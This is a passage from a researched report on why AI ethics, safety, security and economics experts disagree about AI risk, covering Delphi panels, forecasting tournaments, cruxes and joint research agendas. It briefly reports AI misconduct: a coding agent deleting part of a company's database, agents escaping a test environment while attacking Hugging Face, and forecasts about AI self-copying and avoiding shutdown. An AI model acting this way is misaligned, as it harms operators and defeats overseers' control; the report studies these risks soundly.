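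Overreliance on AI came 8th in concern and 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may be more salient to them, or that concern includes things the severity scale misses. The written comments support the second explanation. One expert who chose overreliance had deliberately left out risks that institutions would probably fix, and described overreliance as silent, gradual and very hard to reverse. Such an expert could reasonably give it a modest severity score for the years before 2030 and still want work on it to start now.

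### What experts see of each other

Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, including AI-generated ones. According to the summary on AI systems that pursue their own goals, some experts thought AI had no goals of its own. One panelist objected that a system doesn't need humanlike goals to act against its user's intentions. The panelist described a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database while working through its own checklist, which gave both sides a specific case to examine rather than the nature of AI in general.

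Some experts changed their minds. After reading others' comments, one raised their rating of education's vulnerability to interacting AI systems from minimal to high, citing the private student data that schools hold.

Anonymity keeps panelists from deferring to a famous name, but it also hides each commenter's expertise. One expert argued that companies that deploy AI should bear more responsibility for security flaws than those that develop the models, because a flaw lies in the whole system around a model. Other panelists might have given that argument more weight if they had known it came from a security specialist, or less if it came from someone with no experience running such systems.

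Histograms have a similar weakness. If 70 of 100 raters come from one field, the chart mostly shows that field's view. The other 30 may mistake that view for agreement across fields and move toward it. Labeling the answers by field would show where the fields differ, but it might also encourage raters to side with their colleagues.

The form also filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time, so an unchanged rating can mean either that the expert considered the objections and rejected them or that she skipped the question.

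### When the average describes nobody

The published figures give some idea of how much the experts disagreed. A 95% interval for an average extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. If all 120 specialists rated dangerous capabilities, the standard deviation of their answers was roughly:

(26.4 − 16.9) / (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

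That is more than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, many experts must have given low figures while some gave very high ones.

An invented panel of 120 shows how misleading the average could be. Suppose 84 of its members give a catastrophe a 5% chance and 36 give it a 60% chance:

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%

The 95% interval runs from about 17% to 26%, nearly the same as in the real study, but no member gave an estimate within 16 points of the average. The real answers were probably less neatly divided, though the average and its interval are also consistent with a split like this.

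This doesn't make averaging wrong. A government that trusts all 120 experts equally and wants to minimize expected losses should use 21.5%. The trouble comes when the two groups belong to different fields, because the average then depends on the guest list. If s is the share of the panel that belongs to the more worried group:

Average = 5% + s × 55%

If one expert in ten is worried and estimates 60% while the rest estimate 5%, the average is 10.5%, and it rises to 32.5% if half are worried. Reporting 5% and 60% separately gives readers two figures that don't depend on how many people each field sent. They can then decide how much to trust each group.

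Organizers could instead give each field equal weight, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a field. On a panel of ethics and safety researchers, splitting the safety researchers into two fields would raise their combined weight from a half to two-thirds.

Subgroup averages can also mislead. Many experts belong to several fields, and a subgroup of ten people gives an unreliable average. If most of the disagreement is within fields, as it was in the economic forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, reporting an average for each field makes the fields look more united than they are. Showing every answer, colored by field, would avoid most of these problems.

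### Where the panel still disagreed

After three rounds, experts mostly agreed that the typical harm would be "substantial", the middle level of the scale. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with little precedent, such as power centralization and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

Some of this disagreement may come from experts interpreting the question differently. In comments on cyberattacks and scams, experts set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $20 billion a year, presumably because that comes to the scale's $100 billion over five years, and concluded that the world had already passed it. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the total loss would count as catastrophic, even if AI made society better off.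 Someone who adds up losses this way could put the probability near 100%, while someone who imagines one sudden disaster might say 2%, so averaging their estimates would combine answers to two different questions.

Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60% matching it. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, so a panel in which 55% chose the median could reach consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's.

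The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap comes from the scale. When the median is 5 out of 5, more than half the answers must be 5 because nobody can go higher, which automatically meets the 50% requirement. A median of 3 can come from answers spread over the whole scale.

The 90% rule also lets a small group disagree without affecting the result. Among experts who named their type of employer, 4.0% worked at leading AI companies and 5.3% in government. If these shares held for a given question, everyone in both groups could have rejected the majority's answer and the study would still have reported consensus. The rule could likewise hide the dissent of a field with few experts on the panel.

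More rounds may not help when the dispute is about values. One expert compared holding AI developers responsible for users' behavior to blaming a knife manufacturer for stabbings. Another thought cloud companies shared responsibility for biased systems because they decide which bias checks their customers can afford. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, while those about vulnerability are largely about facts. They suggest adversarial collaboration for disputes their method couldn't settle.

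### What results by field could show

Saeri and colleagues don't report rankings by field. The charts on MIT's *Delphi findings* page sort answers only by severity, likelihood and concern. The published profile of the panel covers region, type of employer, gender and areas of expertise, but not discipline.

The researchers have made their data public. If the files link each person's answers to their areas of expertise, others could try to group the experts by field. The groups would be rough, because the average expert claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. A group of "discrimination experts", for example, would include many people who also rated dangerous capabilities.

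That overlap could also make it possible to compare two risks using the same raters. One hundred experts claimed expertise in discrimination, and 125 in AI systems that pursue their own goals. If the two choices were unrelated, about 46 people claimed both, and their ratings would show which of the two risks they considered worse.

A simpler test would be to give each field equal weight and check whether weapons and cyberattacks were still the top concerns. If they were, the panel's uneven membership would matter less. But if each field had a different top concern, the published ranking would mainly reflect how many people each field had on the panel.

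### Panels that write text

Other panels write reports instead of giving ratings. More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members also write assessments.

Text can include the reasons behind a disagreement, which a rating of 5% or 60% leaves out, but it can also leave unclear how many people hold each view. For example, the invented panel, split 84 to 36, could agree to the sentence "A catastrophe is possible, but experts disagree about how likely it is." So could a panel on which 119 people say 1% and one says 60%.

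Careful wording can make a draft acceptable to people who want opposite policies. For example, someone who wants strict rules now and someone who wants better data first can both accept the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma". The phrase describes the choice well but doesn't show which option most of the report's authors prefer.

The result also depends on who approves the final text. If every member must approve each sentence, a few objectors can weaken it until it has little content. If the chair decides, the report may leave out a minority's view unless it has room for dissent. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a reader who thinks that statement exaggerated the danger has reason to ask how his co-authors could record an objection.

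A written report could state how many experts are on each side and which fields they come from, without scoring every judgment. A minister would learn far more from reading that 12 of 100 authors, most of them economists, considered a risk overstated than from reading that "some experts disagree".

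## Adversarial collaboration and other ways to locate disagreement

A Delphi study can measure how far apart experts are, but it doesn't require them to find out why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute study it together. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Nobody can run such a test on human extinction, so researchers who apply the method to AI risk use forecasts instead.

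Organizers of an adversarial collaboration start by choosing people whose views are far apart and agreeing on definitions, because two people who mean different things by "catastrophe" may not disagree. The participants exchange arguments and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute. They then forecast the answers, say how each answer would affect their view, and redo their original estimates so that the organizers can measure any change.

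Even in ordinary science, few people abandon their position. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations described a shift in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of them had learned when each side's theory held.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for four months to forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants competed in teams for money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The tournament produced the extinction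 estimates, 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

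The first pattern is reasonable for someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people. That person should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain this way, but they show that these participants misjudged other people, not that they misjudged AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 FRI ran a smaller project with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, summarizes what happened. All the figures below except the group sizes are medians:

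| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
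| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two groups agreed that it would probably arrive this century, but disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics thought that AI would take much longer to far surpass people in everything, that killing every human would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger.

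The fall from 25% to 20% is weak evidence of persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's notes. A comparison group that gave estimates on the same dates without joining the discussions would have shown how much people's views were changing anyway.

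The groups came much closer on severe harm over 1,000 years. That question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap by 2100 comes from the time horizon and how much from the definition of catastrophe. FRI's definition was met only if humanity died out or collapsed for at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or an economy of less than $1 trillion. A permanent worldwide dictatorship wouldn't count if people stayed numerous and productive.

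Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which FRI took as moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause their disagreement. One reader of the results disagreed in part, because the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the point that group had put first, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

This omission may matter, because FRI also reports that the skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. If an argument has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 33% chance of being right (0.8⁵). But if survival requires five independent safeguards to work, each with the same 80% chance, humanity's chance of surviving is also 33%. The same calculation can therefore support either side, depending on whether catastrophe or survival requires everything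 to go right.

The groups also started from different precedents. Skeptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Another reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to use longer arguments, whatever kind they prefer. A third replied that long arguments about the future still usually turn out wrong.

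### How much a crux is worth

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) rates questions by their "value of information", or how much someone expects the answer to change her estimate. A question has little value if it is about an event that would greatly change her estimate but will almost certainly not happen.

FRI gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Without it, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. These figures have to average out to her present estimate:

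0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

To find the value of the question, compare it with asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. The oracle would remove all her uncertainty. One standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is entropy:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Her uncertainty is now H(0.25) = 0.562. After she learns whether the reassuring event happened, it will on average be:

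0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297) = 0.533

The question removes 0.029, or about 5% of what the oracle would remove. In FRI's matching example, a skeptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming event. His estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. By the same formula, his question removes about 9% of what the oracle would. FRI chose these examples to illustrate questions that are 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle. At least half the participants in each group had a question at least that good.

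A question can inform both sides without bringing them together. Suppose two people consider whether a laboratory will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030:

| | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that the laboratory finds the ability | 60% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 26% | 5.5% | 20.5 points |
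| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 11% | 0.5% | 10.5 points |

Finding the ability would worry them both and slightly widen the gap. If its real chance is 35%, halfway between their forecasts, the expected gap is:

0.35 × 20.5 + 0.65 × 10.5 = 14 points

The gap shrinks by five points because the two people expect different answers. If they had agreed on the chance of finding the ability, the expected gap would not have changed, because each person's present estimate already averages over the possible answers. A crux should therefore be expected to bring people together only if they already disagree about it in the short term.

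FRI's participants found few such questions. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI has dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Answering it would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.48, or about 5%. Skeptics unmoved by theory said a real demonstration would change their estimates, while concerned participants would be reassured by years of progress without one.

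Even this question may be hard to settle. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute post asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant running spare copies on several cloud services or breaking into secured computing clusters, which would be much harder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test environment, but that alone doesn't show they could copy themselves and resist being shut down.

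Most of the other good questions mattered to only one group. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes for either group. But both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. FRI suspects this is mainly because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something, though deference could also explain it.

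McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They wrote 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then rated. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

One of the highest-rated questions asked whether AI systems in some country would take away people's access to basic institutions by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or legally barring more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs. The question was rated 3.55% as informative as an oracle, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. An ethics researcher would consider such an event a serious harm in itself, while these forecasters treated it as evidence about extinction. Only eight people rated the question, so one person could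 have produced much of the average.

### Which side's forecasts were more accurate?

By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

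| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Advances in the same kind of language model probably contributed to all four, so together they are closer to one success for the experts than to four. Multiplying the ratios would make the whole set about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but that calculation assumes the results are independent.

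The experts did worse on some climate questions. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The results don't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, because accuracy across the tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. A person can also correctly predict that AI will win a mathematics medal and still be wrong about whether it will threaten anyone. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

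### Facts, causes, forecasts and values

Bringing opponents together takes months, so another approach is to analyze what they have already said. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many about technology. They extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises behind each, from episodes dated April 2018 to March 2026. They divided the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and had the models fill in premises that speakers left unstated.

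The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for incompatible premises. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it didn't depend on another one. For example, the models found three root disagreements between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop bad ones, and whether past success with countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

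The average shares of root disagreements were:

| Disagreement about | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | about a third |

Most of the remaining disagreements concerned definitions. In the debate on existential risk, factual claims made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, so the speakers disagreed less about the present than about what would follow from it.

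Values mattered most in the debate about AI companions. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, questioned whether the relief an artificial partner provides is as good as a human relationship, but he didn't dispute a chatbot maker's evidence that its product reduced loneliness. This part of the study used only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

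Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against summaries of 30 interviews and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the models can find arguments in a summary. The students didn't check the later step of sorting disagreements into types, which can be hard to tell apart. For example, "AI will take most jobs" is a forecast, but adding "because it is cheaper" also makes it a causal claim.

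Koçak and colleagues point out that FRI's collaboration also found disagreements about causes and forecasts rather than moral conflict. The match between the two findings is weaker evidence than it seems, because FRI chose participants who had answered a question about probability differently. Two people with opposite values can give the same probability of extinction, and hardly anyone on either side wants extinction to happen. Values would matter much more if participants were asked how much to spend on preventing extinction rather than discrimination.

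### Pairing ethics and safety researchers

None of these projects compared ethics researchers with safety researchers. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were either highly concerned experts or relatively skeptical superforecasters, so their results can't separate the effect of people's views on risk from the effect of their training. The podcast study compares optimists with pessimists on one topic at a time, so it would never pair two pessimists who agree about every danger but disagree about which deserves the next grant.

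A project that paired the fields could recruit equal numbers of participants from each field's conferences and pay everyone for the same number of hours. It should start by having participants say how they would divide $10 million between named projects, such as an audit of benefits software and research on keeping control of AI systems. The probability of extinction would be a worse opening question because it is mainly one field's subject.

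The organizers would then have to separate beliefs from values. Suppose the audit is worth 1 unit, and the control research is worth p × w, where p is the probability of the disaster it addresses and w is its value if that disaster would otherwise happen. An ethics researcher believes p is 0.1% and sets w at 100. A safety researcher believes p is 5% and sets w at 2,000. Combining each person's values with both beliefs gives the value of the control research:

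| | If p is 0.1% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics researcher's values (w = 100) | 0.1 | 5 |
| Safety researcher's values (w = 2,000) | 2 | 100 |

The ethics researcher would fund the audit given her own estimate of p, but she would fund the control research if she accepted her colleague's estimate, so evidence about p is a crux for her. The safety researcher would fund the control research under either estimate. If the ethics researcher set w at 10 instead, the control research would be worth at most 0.5 to her, and no forecast of p in this range would change either person's choice.

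For disputes about values, the organizers could fix the facts by telling everyone to assume that faulty hospital software and an engineered pandemic have the same expected deaths, then ask which they would prevent first. Any remaining disagreement shouldn't come from forecasts, but some people may quietly substitute their own numbers, so the organizers should also ask for reasons. They could ask someone who puts rights first whether any number of deaths would justify a discriminatory system. The goal would be for each side to describe the other's values in terms the other accepts, since there may be no answer that both should converge on.

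Participants should also say which policies they support, because people who give very different probabilities may still support similar policies. One of FRI's skeptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance, since both are far too high.

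## Risks that several fields rank highly, and proposals for shared agendas

Researchers in most of the fields worry about concentrated power, cyberattacks, corrupted information, races between developers, and weak oversight. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel, which included experts from different fields, also rated the first four highly. Without a survey that compares all four fields, the table can show only how researchers in each field could come to worry about these risks, not how highly they rank them.

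| Risk | Ethics researchers | Safety researchers | Security specialists | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | People can't contest the decisions of a few companies | A small group or an AI system could take control permanently | One provider becomes a single target | Dominant companies charge more and offer less |
| Cyberattacks | Some victims have much more to lose | AI agents may attack on their own | AI makes attacks cheaper and faster | Companies underspend on defense because others bear part of the loss |
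| Corrupted information | Propaganda and fake images hurt voters and vulnerable groups | A misinformed society responds badly to danger | Attackers use fakes to deceive people | Manipulation can be profitable |
| Races | Companies release systems before checking whom they harm | Developers have less time to make systems safe | Developers neglect security | A cautious company loses customers |
| Weak oversight | Nobody answers for the harm | People can't check or stop a system | Nobody limits what a system can reach | Companies know more about their products than regulators do |

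Of the risks that several fields rank highly, cyberattacks are the one they define most similarly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers now also cover jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). Researchers may still disagree about whether the likely attacker is a criminal or the AI system itself, but many of the same defenses work against both.

Agreement about concentrated power is shallower. If one company sold 80% of AI services and a government considered splitting it into five, an economist who sees concentration as a market failure would expect lower prices. A safety researcher who fears a permanent loss of human influence might oppose the split, because five companies could race each other and would be harder to supervise. An ethics researcher who sees concentration as an injustice would think little had changed if none of the five let rejected loan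 applicants appeal.

"Oversight" has at least two meanings. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers mainly see governance as a way to decide who is liable, while safety researchers see it as a way to keep systems technically reliable. Roytburg and Miller see common ground between accountability and scalable oversight, because both require people to supervise complex systems reliably. But supervision and accountability can each exist without the other. For example, a company could supervise its model perfectly without being accountable to anyone.

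The fields also overlap only partly on corrupted information, since the NCSC left propaganda campaigns out of its assessment of AI threats. There is broader agreement about AI races. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that most papers on the subject conclude that competition weakens precautions. The main disagreement is over whether developers and governments can make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate.

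### Near-term and long-term concerns

Researchers have made several proposals for turning this overlap into joint work. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the split between near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They argue that people worried about the distant future should care about current policies and collaborations because these could affect that future. They also say that people worried about current harms could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency planning.

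This advice is useful where such links exist. A law that makes companies report incidents today may still be in force when AI is far more capable, but better speech recognition for Black speakers may do nothing to keep future systems under control. A link also gives researchers a reason to read each other's work, though their priorities may still differ.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, would rather replace the distinction. They argue that it combines four separate questions, each with a range of possible answers:

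- Does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Does it look at immediate effects or at effects far in the future?
- How certain and well understood are those effects?
- How extreme are they?

Biased mortgage software is a current system, but its effects can reach a family's grandchildren, so neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits it. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect the long-term effects of current systems because such effects don't fit either label.

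The labels also cause misunderstandings. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, disputed Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect such systems to arrive soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't assume such systems would arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk at that point.

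Asking the four questions separately clarifies a dispute but may not end it. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between studying extreme effects and studying effects that are certain may be a central cause of the divide. They add that someone who prioritizes the worst-off will probably work on social justice wherever she stands on that tension.

### Agreeing on policy but not on reasons

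Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, accept that some disagreements will last. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle a practical question and set aside their reasons. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The method suits disputes that nobody can resolve soon but that hold up urgent decisions.

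Stix and Maas suggest four areas for such agreements: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities shape what people see and believe. A person could want to restrict those tools because they manipulate citizens now, or because one generation might someday use them to make its values permanent.

For example, suppose a proposed law would require 1,000 hours of outside testing before a company releases a model. An ethics researcher wants 800 of those hours spent on discrimination, and a safety researcher wants 800 spent on dangerous capabilities. If each would rather have 500 hours for their own concern than no law, they can campaign for it together. But they may stop working together if the next model turns out to be very good at hacking and the safety researcher wants all 1,000 hours.

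Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle. Agreeing early on one policy could also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst result is agreement on a vague principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and commits nobody to anything. They recommend specific measures instead, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

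Their evidence that unity brings influence comes from three historical cases. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. Biologists agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering in 1975, and scientists opposed to missile defenses helped make a 1972 arms treaty possible. Three hand-picked cases can't show that unity caused these outcomes. The opponents of missile defense also shared a goal from the start, while ethics and safety researchers would first have to find one.

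Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that both camps use ordinary risk management. They would place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher compare the camps to two executives at a chemical company, one worried about spills and the other about the company's long-term survival, where competent management would plan for both.

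But a company has a board that can divide the budget between the two executives, and the research fields have no equivalent. Sætra and Danaher also recognize that some people consider the grid itself political, because the choice of risks favors certain views. In their illustration, bias has a lower impact than extinction. Someone with a strict rights-based view would reject the grid altogether.

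### Five joint research problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a narrower proposal. They leave the fields' values and institutions alone and look for research problems that need both. They identify five:

| Problem | Why it needs both fields |
|---|---|
| What evaluations can establish | Many benchmarks don't define what they measure, and a test for truthfulness inside a model may really detect words such as "not" |
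| How safeguards interfere with each other | Methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups |
| How open AI models should be | Anyone can misuse an open model, but closed models leave a few companies in control |
| How many AI systems behave together | Systems that are safe alone may fail together, especially if they share components |
| How the public can oversee a race | Competition weakens precautions, and auditors need the knowledge and authority to respond |

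The conflict between safeguards is probably the easiest to study. For instance, a filter might cut toxic posts from ten per 1,000 to one, but wrongly block 2% of harmless posts in standard English and 6% in a minority dialect. A safety team that counted only toxic posts would call the filter a success, while an ethics team that compared error rates might want to remove it. A joint team could look for a version that blocks nearly as many toxic posts but fewer harmless posts in the dialect.

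Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew the five problems from the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sorted these papers into themes, and nobody checked the sorting against an independent judgment. Some of the evidence is also thin, with only six papers on the safety of many AI systems together.

The papers also show where joint work is missing. Researchers who engage with the other field write less about making systems robust and more about whose values a system should follow. About 31% of papers that engage with both fields covered moral reasoning, compared with 10% of those that don't. The proposal leaves out economists and security specialists because the study covered only ethics and safety, although both groups could contribute to work on AI races and open models.

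### Organizations and public statements

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to unite the two fields in one professional body. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider it an early attempt to build a hybrid community, but neither they nor Roytburg and Miller report how many of its members come from each field. A shared venue can at least attract a mix of researchers, since Bo and colleagues recruited both technical and sociotechnical researchers mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI.

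Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They settled on three areas: assessing risks, developing safe systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release (summarized in MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus*, 2025). Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for her work on algorithmic bias, wrote the document with Bengio, Maharaj and other colleagues, but the organizers limited the subject to technical safety, so it shows agreement between countries and employers more than between fields. A new edition came out in 2026.

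The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, covers more subjects. It warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, a list that includes at least one concern from each of the four fields. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), describes support from leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy, but gives no count by field.

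The call asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. It only suggested what some of those limits could be, such as bans on designing bioweapons and on mass surveillance, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. This makes the call easy to sign, but it postpones the hardest part, which is agreeing on the specific limits. A security specialist and a human rights lawyer might both support the call and then disagree about whether police may use facial recognition to find a terrorist.

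The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is more specific. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely. Requiring public support gives people a say even if the technical problems have been solved. For example, they could refuse because they expect to lose their jobs.

More than 700 people had signed the statement when it came out, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the AI Safety Newsletter later reported over 50,000 signers. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, points out that both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed. This wide political range is little evidence of how many ethics researchers or economists signed. Neither this statement nor the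 call for red lines appears to have led to an international agreement by early October 2026.

Some organizations share many of these worries but would choose a different focus. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on accountability instead of AGI. Someone who holds that view could support incident reporting but refuse to sign a statement about superintelligence.

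### The case against a shared agenda

Fields that use the same label for a risk may still compete for money. A foundation that offers $10 million for research on concentrated power may please every field until it has to choose between a study of AI prices, legal help for rejected loan applicants and research on controlling advanced AI. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist whom Sætra and Danaher cite, objected to the focus on extinction partly because funding and attention are limited. Sætra and Danaher reply that the two sides can discuss how scarce these resources are, and may find enough for both. Even then, a foundation with a fixed budget would have to choose which projects to fund.

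One field could also absorb the other. Sætra and Danaher quote Emily Bender's view that people who warn of existential risk are powerful latecomers who overlook earlier work, and so are "not natural allies" of those who study present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers may mention the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods. Their data partly fit this worry. About 47% of bridging papers mentioned discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers, but bridging papers were less likely to work on fairness methods. These differences could be due to chance.

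One field could absorb another without bad intentions. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers who find calls for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a model. A joint project might therefore keep the parts of ethics research that fit into a formula and drop the rest, such as asking whether anyone should build the system at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh try to avoid this by connecting problems while leaving the communities separate. Stix and Maas also don't want the fields to merge, and expect some projects to matter to only one of them. Giving each field control of half a project's budget would protect against absorption more firmly.

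Finally, separate research may find problems that a joint team would miss. Suppose two teams with different methods each have a 40% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 16%:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

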